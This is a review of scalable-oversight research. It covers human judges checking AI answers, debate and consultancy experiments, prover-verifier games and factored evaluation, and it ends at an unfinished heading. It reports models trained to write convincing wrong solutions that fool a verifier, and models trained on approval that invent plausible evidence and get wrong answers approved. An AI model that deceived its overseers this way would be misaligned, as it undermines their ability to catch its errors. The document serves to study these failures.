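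One question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." They differed in a single word, which according to GPT-4 meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other, so a dictionary would settle the question. Other questions were much harder to answer by looking things up. On a question about hearsay, for example, a non-lawyer could find the list of exceptions online and still not know whether the evidence met one.

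People who received the suggested questions scored 73%, and those who didn't scored 74%. After roughly 16 hours of research each, participants were no more accurate than someone who accepted every answer without reading it. This was partly due to the suggestions. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right one.

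The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Research that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones should, on average, make them less confident in the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Several participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. One, unable to settle a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The later participants, who received a $15 bonus for every correct answer, also became more confident in wrong ones.

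Lack of skill could produce the same result without any bias, since a person who doesn't understand hearsay may read the rule that refutes the AI without recognising that it does. Comparing these results with those of people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer would help separate the two explanations, but only ten people worked that way. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to rely on, but its scores suggest that a skilled researcher could find most of the answers online, and that seeing the AI's answer first may help weak researchers while holding back strong ones. That would fit the fact-checking experiments, in which people judged uncertain claims best when they saw evidence without the AI's verdict.

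### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

If people tend to accept a single adviser's answer, a second adviser who argues against it might help. This is the idea behind debate, which works only if lies are harder to defend than to expose.

The earliest tests with human judges found no benefit from debate. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for the right and wrong answers to questions about QuALITY stories. The writers supported their arguments with short quotations and earned a bonus when a judge picked their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with each story. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the story and the quotations. Adding the arguments gave no further improvement.

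The researchers wondered whether the arguments had failed because neither side answered the other. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave a more select group of judges five minutes. With only the story and quotations, judges were right 75% of the time, wrong 17% of the time and otherwise declined to answer. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72% of the time and wrong 21% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers raised the penalty for wrong answers, judges declined to answer about a fifth of the questions and were wrong about 13% of the time, with or without the arguments.

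Judges in both studies had the text but lacked the time to read it. Quotations solved most of that problem by showing them where to look, so arguments could add little.

#### Hiding the text completely

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the stories from the judges. Most of the debaters were students on New York University's debate team. In each turn, they could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software marked exact quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

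These experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a judge talks to one adviser who has been told which answer to defend. The adviser defended the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

The researchers scored judges with the formula

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure can expect about −0.47 from the first term, and one who is 95% sure can expect about −0.29. Another round costs only 0.05, so it is worthwhile if it would bring the judge from 90% to 95%. Judges often stopped too soon anyway. In a third of their mistakes, they had ended the debate after one round or right after changing their minds, before anyone could respond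 to their latest reasoning.

In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the adviser had kept the relevant evidence from the judge. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to become more reliable as debaters become more skilled, and consultancy to become less reliable as advisers become more skilled. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, they found no difference between the two methods.

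AI debaters did better a few months later in Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and two possible answers, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This supports Michael and colleagues' expectation, at least for AI judges and questions of this kind.

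#### The missing comparison

A judge who always believes the adviser in consultancy will be right only half the time, but most real systems are right much more often. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without improving on a system that is usually right. In Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it had the full story, so a person who accepted its honest answer would probably have beaten the 88% that people reached by judging debates. This isn't a reason to trust the model, since debate is meant for systems that may be lying.

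A more demanding baseline is open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it thinks is correct. Recchia and colleagues used this baseline in their second experiment, and neither online research nor AI-written guidance improved on it. In 2026, they wrote that they knew of no public test with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy. They had not tested debates with several rounds, so their results don't show that debate would fail.

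### Lacking a text and lacking a skill

Michael and colleagues limited the length of debates partly because, with enough rounds, the debaters could reveal the whole story and the judge would then know as much as they did. Showing a judge more text can close a gap in information but not a gap in skill. Someone who reads a complete proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics may still be unable to tell whether it is right. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their judges lacked information but were "otherwise as capable", and that access to information is only one way in which a future model could be stronger than its supervisors.

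An exact quotation from a hidden story is therefore much like a path drawn through a maze, because software confirms that the words are in the text and the judge needs only ordinary reading skills to understand them. As in fact-checking, though, a genuine quotation can mislead. In one question, Parrish and colleagues asked judges about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some people. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Writers for both sides quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The writer defending the right answer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge can't confirm that from quotations alone. Michael and colleagues used only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, which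 makes their 84% more impressive than if a single quotation had settled each question.

Two newer studies tested debate without hiding a story from the judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many already had firm beliefs. Debate between AI systems raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single AI adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The single adviser tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. Debate also helped people who started with a mistaken belief, which a hidden-story experiment can't test because its judges have no beliefs about the story. In the other study, by Carro and colleagues, people corrected their judgements through debate but weaker AI judges did not.

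These results are closer to real oversight, but assessing a claim about COVID-19 may still depend more on knowing the facts than on specialist reasoning. To study a clearer gap in skill, researchers often use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. They designed the questions to be "Google-proof", so that skilled people from other fields usually get them wrong even with access to the web. Such a person may be unable to tell whether an AI's explanation is right, even after reading it closely and searching the web.

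Models already do well on these questions. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered 59.5% correctly, while guessing among the four options would get 25%. Today's much stronger models can do better. A scientist from outside the relevant field who overrules such a model is more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one.

### Experts who can only rule out an answer

The GPT-5 nano score comes from Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*. Experts are reliable only in their own fields. For example, a cardiologist may not be able to say what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. Yin and colleagues show how to use many such partial judgements to estimate how often an AI is right, even if no single person could answer the questions.

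Suppose each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist's field. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in their field. If the specialist says yes, the question now has a known answer. If the specialist says no, one option has been ruled out. An AI that is right never chooses a correctly ruled-out option. An AI that is wrong has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. So if the AI chooses the ruled-out option in a share r of these cases, its estimated accuracy is

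accuracy = 1 − (K − 1)r.

For example, suppose there are four options and specialists rule one out in each of 300 cases. If the AI chose the ruled-out option in 30 of them, r is 10%. The AI must be wrong about three times that often, so its accuracy is about 70%.

Each rule-out contains less information than a full answer, so researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many to reach the same precision, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. That is nearly four times as many with four options and 70% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

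The estimates varied accordingly. For an AI that sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, rule-outs gave 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from full answers. For one that sorted a small set of Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, they gave 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from full answers. Combining the two kinds of judgement gave steadier estimates. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the systems it found outperformed hand-designed ones on GPQA, mathematics and the medical abstracts.

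No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the rule-outs from answers they already had, so the simulated specialists never made a mistake. The formula would magnify mistakes by real specialists. If they ruled out the right answer in 2% of cases, a perfect AI would appear 94% accurate with four options but only 70% with 16.

The method also measures a system's overall accuracy and does little to identify which answers are wrong. With four options, a randomly chosen rule-out exposes only a third of the wrong answers. To check a particular answer, it would be better to ask a specialist in that answer's field, such as a cardiologist when the AI diagnoses heart disease. The advantage of random selection is that researchers can collect the judgements once and use them to test any number of systems. Both approaches need an expert for every possible answer. A research plan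 that combines several fields may have no such expert, because each specialist could find their own part sound while missing a flaw in how the parts fit together.

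## Can models be trained to give answers that people can check?

Researchers have trained a language model to write solutions to simple maths problems that people can judge quickly, but the model then solved fewer problems than it otherwise could have. The method needs problems with known answers, and the people in the experiment could have solved the problems themselves with more time. Training a model to win people's approval may instead make its mistakes harder to spot, although the best-known experiment on this has serious flaws. Developers can also change how a model's reasoning appears on the screen without retraining the model.

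### What happens when only the answer counts

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for reaching the right final answer. The model learned to solve many more problems, but it also began to solve each one in several ways, and its solutions grew longer until they were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

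Paid contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging a model's solutions as the model was trained more heavily. They made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's research summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

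The solutions had become less legible, meaning that an overseer reading them would judge their correctness less accurately and more slowly. The reward did not depend on whether a reader could follow the solution, although nobody had trained the model to confuse readers.

### A game between two models

To keep solutions easy to check, Kirchner and colleagues set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier scores how likely each one is to be right. The verifier stands in for a person who is less capable than the system, and it can score far more solutions than people could.

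The game is meant to produce two properties. Completeness means that the verifier accepts right answers from an honest prover. Soundness means that it rejects wrong answers whatever the prover writes. If v(x, z) is the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for solution z to problem x, and h(x) is the honest prover's solution, then perfect completeness and soundness would mean

v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every problem x, and

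v(x, z) = 0 for every wrong solution z.

A verifier needs to be both complete and sound, because one that accepts every solution is complete and one that rejects every solution is sound. Kirchner and colleagues also require the honest prover to be right every time, and their definition of soundness covers only wrong solutions that a prover of the same kind could write. They don't expect real models to meet either standard perfectly.

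Training runs in rounds, each with two stages:

1. The verifier studies right and wrong solutions to the same problems and learns to score the right ones higher. The solutions come from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives problems with an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful role earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly. The sneaky role earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

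Both models then return to their starting state before the next round. The only change is that the verifier's training data now includes the latest sneaky solutions, so a trick that fooled the verifier in one round should fail in the next.

For the reward, let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of the prover's attempts at the same problem in the same role. Let a be +1 if the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. Then

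reward = a × V′ if V′ is above zero, and −1 otherwise.

A helpful solution that scores 2 points above average for convincingness gets a reward of 2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong. For a sneaky solution, the signs are reversed. Any solution that scores below average gets −1, so a right helpful solution that scores below average gets a lower reward than a wrong one that scores just above it.

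Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. It worked less well, apparently because the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly settled into different styles. A verifier could tell them apart by style without learning anything about correctness. With the main reward, the two kinds of solution became so similar by the last round that a very small model could hardly distinguish them.

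Kirchner and colleagues also prove that in an idealised game, where the prover can write any solution, every stable outcome has a complete and sound verifier. The proof doesn't cover real training, because language models can't produce every possible solution and training may never reach a stable outcome.

### The human test and the legibility tax

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements on solutions from the starting model, the model trained for correctness alone, and the helpful prover after each round. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and worked without a calculator, scratch paper or feedback.

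People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the training rounds. By the end, people judged these solutions about as well as the starting model's, which were easy to follow because that model had learned from human-written derivations.

The helpful prover solved 60% of problems, while the model trained for correctness alone solved 80%, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be legible as well as correct. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover improved half as much as the model trained for correctness alone. Together, these figures imply that the starting model solved about 40%.

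| | Problems solved | How well people judged the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | about 40% | well |
| Trained for correctness alone | about 80% | with nearly twice as many errors |
| Helpful prover | about 60% | about as well as the starting model's |

A loss of accuracy this large could cancel the benefit of legibility. Suppose people misjudge 10% of the helpful prover's solutions and 20% of those from the model trained for correctness alone, whether the solutions are right or wrong. Out of 100 problems, they would accept 54 of the helpful prover's 60 right solutions and 4 of its 40 wrong ones. They would accept 64 of the other model's 80 right solutions and 4 of its 20 wrong ones. The less legible model does better because it makes half as many mistakes.

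These error rates are only an illustration. Legibility would matter more if the stronger model's remaining mistakes were especially hard to spot. The legibility tax may also be smaller than it looks. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they could have stopped the correctness training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but easier to read.

### How weak can the verifier be?

The game worked similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions contained many empty phrases. For example, one problem asked for the age of a girl's father, and the correct answer was 45. The prover's solution concluded that he had paid 385 dollars, after repeatedly stating that it would "introduce some useful notations".

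Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover learned to solve the problems well, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier didn't get harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check solutions at all, while a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. They can't rule out that better training settings would have made training work with both verifiers.

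Within the range where the method worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers tested this by training separate provers solely to fool the verifiers. After the first round, none of these provers succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute, but verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable until round 4.

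If the lower limit is real, a developer who keeps enlarging the prover would eventually have to enlarge the weak verifier too, which would make it a less natural stand-in for a person.

### Solutions written to deceive

The sneaky prover's early solutions were often absurd. One solution to a problem about leftover lemonade relied partly on the claim that women who sell lemonade often have many relatives. By round 3, a solution could have only one wrong step. In one problem, two flatmates needed enough paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covered 400. The solution gave 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it had them buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. Some high-scoring late solutions still contained blatant mistakes, including one that counted 14 days from the start of November to the end of February.

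In a pilot study, people also seemed to find the later sneaky solutions harder to judge, which would suggest that solutions that fool a small model also fool people. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the study may be flawed. Ten people judged the rounds in order over about a month, with a minute per solution. Practice should have made them more accurate over time, but fatigue could account for the decline.

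The main test didn't include sneaky solutions. Its wrong answers came from the helpful prover, which had been penalised in training for convincing mistakes. The test therefore shows that people can judge solutions intended to be correct. It doesn't show whether they would catch solutions intended to deceive them, which soundness requires.

The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions, so the training that made its helpful solutions easier to check also gave it practice at writing convincing wrong ones. A developer who released such a model would need to be sure it stayed in the helpful role, which overseers can't assume of a system they don't yet trust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky solutions to train other models to find mistakes, which would not require releasing the sneaky prover.

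### Would it work on problems people can't solve?

One test problem asked for the total weight of five animals and their container. Anyone who can add could check the answer in a few minutes, but the contractors had difficulty because they had only 45 seconds, so the time limit substituted for a difference in ability. Clearer solutions reduced the time needed for checking, as the highlighted path did in the maze experiments. They may help much less when the checker lacks the necessary knowledge, as the non-lawyers did when judging questions about hearsay.

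The training also relied on an answer key, because both models' rewards depended on whether each final answer was right. Nobody has a key for the problems on which people most need help. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would still write legible solutions in subjects without them, but they couldn't test this because they trained on only one collection of problems.

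Another weakness of an answer key is that it checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by a bad argument counts as correct. This may be rare in short arithmetic problems, but a mathematician checking a proof already knows the intended conclusion and has to judge the argument, so an answer key would not help.

Some conclusions may not have a legible justification. Kirchner and colleagues mention recognising a face, which people do easily but can't explain in words.

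### Separating the solver from the translator

The legibility tax arises when the same text has to serve as both the model's working and its explanation to a reader. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using a separate model for each, partly because training a model to make its working look good might teach it to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee tried this in 2026. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier could check.

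The translator also has two roles. In the "faithful" role, it must keep the solver's final answer and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. "Faithful" here means only that the translation gives the same final answer as the solver, not that it describes how the solver got there.

A translator that had to defend every answer from the solver would sometimes defend mistakes. Kim and Lee therefore designed the reward so that, when the solver was wrong, more convincing translations lost more reward if they were faithful and scored above average. This again requires an answer key during training.

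They used much smaller models than Kirchner and colleagues, with about 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. On grade-school problems, the solver's solutions were correct 57.0% of the time before translation and 56.9% after. A single model trained in the ordinary prover–verifier game was correct only 22.3% of the time.

The tax almost disappeared, largely because of the design. A translator that copies the solver's answer is as accurate as the solver, even if nobody can follow the translation. Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and better organised, and that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. They didn't test the translations with people, so nobody knows whether people would find them easier to judge.

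The comparison with 22.3% may also be too favourable, because the single model had to write its checkable solution without first working the problem out privately. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. If so, a single model that worked the problem out first might also avoid much of the loss of accuracy.

### Rewarding approval instead of correctness

In the prover–verifier game, the helpful prover is heavily penalized for a convincing wrong answer. If the reward depends only on approval, that answer earns as much as a right one. Kirchner and colleagues tested this kind of reward by training a prover on the verifier's score alone. In each round, the prover eventually learned to exploit the verifier, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier on the failures generally made it harder to exploit, but people did not get significantly better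 at judging the solutions, although that human result comes from the same flawed pilot.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of such training on people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human approval. For the questions, the reward came from a model trained either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people checking programs mostly wrote a few simple tests.

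Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge the answers, with the text in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes each to judge the programs, and could run them.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after | All judgements wrong, before | All judgements wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
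| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the models were hardly more accurate. With two options per question, people who were wrong 58.5% of the time did worse than they would have by guessing at random.

The trained model invented more plausible evidence. It also contradicted itself less often, which removed one of the clues people had relied on in the fact-checking experiments. Its programs became harder to read, and people had to rely more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. Before training, the model's attempt at the same problem had passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

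Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less, and people judging programs became better calibrated. This seems to conflict with Kirchner and colleagues' finding that correctness training makes maths solutions unreadable. The difference may be due to the models and tasks, which differed between the two studies, or to the length of training, since Kirchner and colleagues found that legibility got worse the longer training continued.

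#### Did the training cause the deception?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The reward models never received the texts they were judging arguments about. The model in training received only the beginning of each text, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could only assess how plausible its arguments sounded.

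Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full texts, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they removed the full texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy was barely better than guessing, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not reappear. The missing text therefore can't be the only cause of that pattern, although they attribute the pattern entirely to it in their summary.

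The human study was not repeated, and the programming model was not retrained. The programming experiment had milder problems, since about a third of the prompts were cut off. The model also had to keep its programs short, which might explain why they became dense and hard to read.

The human results still show that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models, but the criticism makes it doubtful that ordinary training would produce such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

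The original researchers defended leaving out the texts as realistic, since judges in the earlier debate experiments hadn't seen the stories either. But those judges knew which quotations were genuine because software had checked them, while the reward model couldn't tell real quotations from invented ones. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to standard training but a reasonable warning about oversight where the judge can't confirm any of the evidence.

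*RLHS* (2025) studied people who used a model to help them decide whether to buy something. The participants rated their satisfaction right after deciding and again after learning the outcome. Satisfaction with a model trained on immediate feedback fell sharply once people knew the outcome. Training on simulated hindsight reduced this drop and led people to make choices that served them better. This approach can help when an answer's consequences eventually become clear and can be predicted well enough to use in training.

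### Changing only the display

Developers may be able to make a solution easier to check without retraining the model that wrote it. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 125 undergraduates checked solutions to the same kind of grade-school problems, with no time limit. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats and had to say whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

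One group saw ordinary text. Another saw the text one step at a time, with coloured highlights. A third saw simplified program code, and a fourth saw a diagram with arrows linking each number to the results calculated from it. The last three formats, which were interactive, also kept the problem and a short summary of its figures beside the solution.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step found | Average time per solution |
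|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Each interactive format was significantly better than ordinary text on both measures of accuracy. The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in how well people judged the solutions, and no two formats differed significantly in time. The paper gives identical overall test results for all three measures, which is almost certainly a copying error, so the comparisons between formats are safer to rely on.

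Zhou and colleagues describe the 85.6% as an error detection rate, but it also covers judgments of correct solutions. Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. As with the boxes on bird photographs, a higher score might partly reflect greater suspicion. Each student saw only one correct solution, which is too few to show whether the displays also led people to reject good work. The figures for finding the wrong step are more convincing, because the solutions had four to seven steps and someone guessing would pick the wrong step at most a quarter of the time.

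The diagram's gain of 12 percentage points is large for a change that doesn't alter the solution's content, and it carries no legibility tax. But the researchers had labelled the faulty step in advance and made sure that every format preserved it. In ordinary use, a model would have to build the display from a solution whose errors nobody had marked. It might accidentally correct a mistake. It might also copy a figure wrongly into the summary, and a student who checked the steps only against that summary could then approve a solution to a different problem.

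## Can a long argument be split into checks a person can do?

A person can check a long argument by sampling its steps if a wrong conclusion would require many wrong steps. Sampling helps little if one hidden mistake could overturn the conclusion, as in most proofs and programs. Researchers have proved several theorems about what distinguishes these cases, but they have barely tested the methods on people. In one early experiment, people who each judged a single step disagreed widely, even though the arguments averaged only about four steps.

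### Questioning a prover

Suppose Tom is colour-blind and Ana tells him that two balls, which look identical to him, have different colours. Tom can still test the claim. He puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Ana whether he swapped them. Ana will always know if the colours differ, but if they are the same she can only guess, and her chance of being right five times in a row is 1 in 32.

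This is an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Tom never needs to know how Ana sees colour. Computer scientists introduced the idea in the 1980s. The two requirements of the training game between a prover and a verifier, completeness and soundness, come from this theory.

A theorem shows that a verifier can use such questioning to settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take impossibly long. However, as Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), the theorem applies only to computations defined in full mathematical detail. Nobody can define "this passage of the contract is acceptable" in that way. Researchers who apply the theory to AI oversight therefore treat human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can examine.

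### Allowing for human mistakes

Zhang and colleagues adapted the classical theory, in which the verifier never makes a mistake, to a human verifier who sometimes does. In their main example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as Lee's keynote not overlapping with Lee's panel. In each round, she draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails, or if she runs out of time before enough checks have passed.

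Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them. A random draw will miss the problem 19 times out of 20. Let q be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, which is 0.95 here. Let c be the lowest chance that the organiser performs a check correctly. A false claim then fails with probability at least c(1 − q), so the check as she carries it out passes a false claim with probability at most

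1 − c(1 − q).

This assumes the worst about her mistakes, namely that a false claim passes every check she gets wrong.

The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by this probability, and a failed check sets it to zero. She accepts the schedule when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance of accepting a false claim she will tolerate. If δ is 0.05, she needs a score of 20.

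The rule works because the score for a false claim doesn't grow on average. The increase after a pass at most offsets the risk of falling to zero. A score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. This is true even if the AI adapts its answers to everything the organiser has asked.

Every extra check gives the organiser another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If a claim must pass n checks and the AI always answers adequately, her chance of accepting a true claim is at least cⁿ. The table shows three cases with δ = 0.05.

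| Chance that a correct check passes a false claim (q) | Chance of performing a check correctly (c) | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 66 | about 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.999 | 59 | about 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 5 | about 95% |

An organiser who gets nine checks in ten right has almost no guarantee of accepting a good schedule. Her real chance may be higher, because the guarantee is calculated as if every mistake made her reject the schedule. To do well with the same weak check, she can make only about one mistake in a thousand. With a check that catches half of all false claims, she can make ten times as many mistakes and still do slightly better.

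### Where a strong check comes from

With only 20 requirements, the organiser would do better to check each one once. If c is 0.999, she would accept a schedule with a conflict at most 0.1% of the time and a good one at least 98% of the time. Random draws waste effort because they repeat requirements she has already checked. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in an example with 100 requirements, where an organiser with a c of 0.9 would need 332 passes. Random checks save work only if a false claim must break many requirements, or if a single check can test the whole claim.

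Freivalds' check, a method from 1977, lets a person test a matrix multiplication without redoing it. Suppose an AI claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The person picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies B by the list, and then multiplies A by the result. Separately, they multiply C by the same list. If C is right, the two results always match. If any entry in C is wrong, at least one digit in the list affects the two results differently. With the other digits fixed, the results can match for at most one of that digit's two values, so the check catches any wrong answer at least half the time.

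Zhang and colleagues compared five of these checks with multiplying two 20×20 tables in full, using assumed figures for how tiring each task is. A person doing the five checks would accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time, while a person doing the full multiplication could accept one 6.2% of the time because of their own errors. The comparison depends heavily on the assumed figures, since the full multiplication would also meet the 5% target set by Zhang and colleagues if it were half as taxing.

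The value of q must come from the structure of the task, and for most arguments nobody knows its value. A lawyer who asks an AI five searching questions about a legal opinion has no basis for saying that each good answer halves the chance that the opinion is wrong. The AI can also steer a conversation towards questions it answers well. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the organiser choose questions on a hunch, but give her credit only for the chance that a question was drawn at random. If she draws at random in one round out of five, the number of passes needed rises from 332 to 1,663.

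They ran no trial with people, so c is also unknown. They simulated conversations in which one language model questioned another, but without prescribed checks or a running score. On the GPQA science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right initial answers and 15% of its wrong ones without revision. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones. A conversation that looks like cross-examination can evidently be worthless as evidence if the questioner can't judge the replies.

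### People judging one step each

In an experiment by the research organisation Ought (2020), William Saunders and four colleagues tested factored evaluation, in which each judge sees only one step of an argument. The experiment gives some idea of how reliably people can judge single steps.

The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. After reading a review, an expert wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations as evidence against each step. Judges who hadn't read the review then rated how likely one step was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. The researchers collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims.

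With the best settings, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results. They also used roughly the most sceptical judge's rating for each step, because ratings varied widely between judges. Two other reasonable settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55%, only slightly better than the 51% from rejecting every claim.

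The judges accepted only 42% of true claims, which shows how quickly errors add up over several steps. The arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If the steps were independent and equally hard, judges who passed about 81% of sound steps would accept 42% of true claims. To accept 90%, they would have to pass about 97.5% of sound steps, and an even higher share in longer arguments.

Ought also examined nine false claims that the method had accepted under one setting. In eight of them, judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim, that a film featured high-school activists, was supported by quotations from a review that called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but this was hard to show in a short quotation, so dividing the argument had removed the context a judge needed to see the problem.

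Some of these faults are fixable. The second expert could only quote the review, not explain what was wrong with a step, and several of the original claims were ambiguous. But even in these short arguments about one-page reviews, most steps were far less reliable than the conference organiser would need.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

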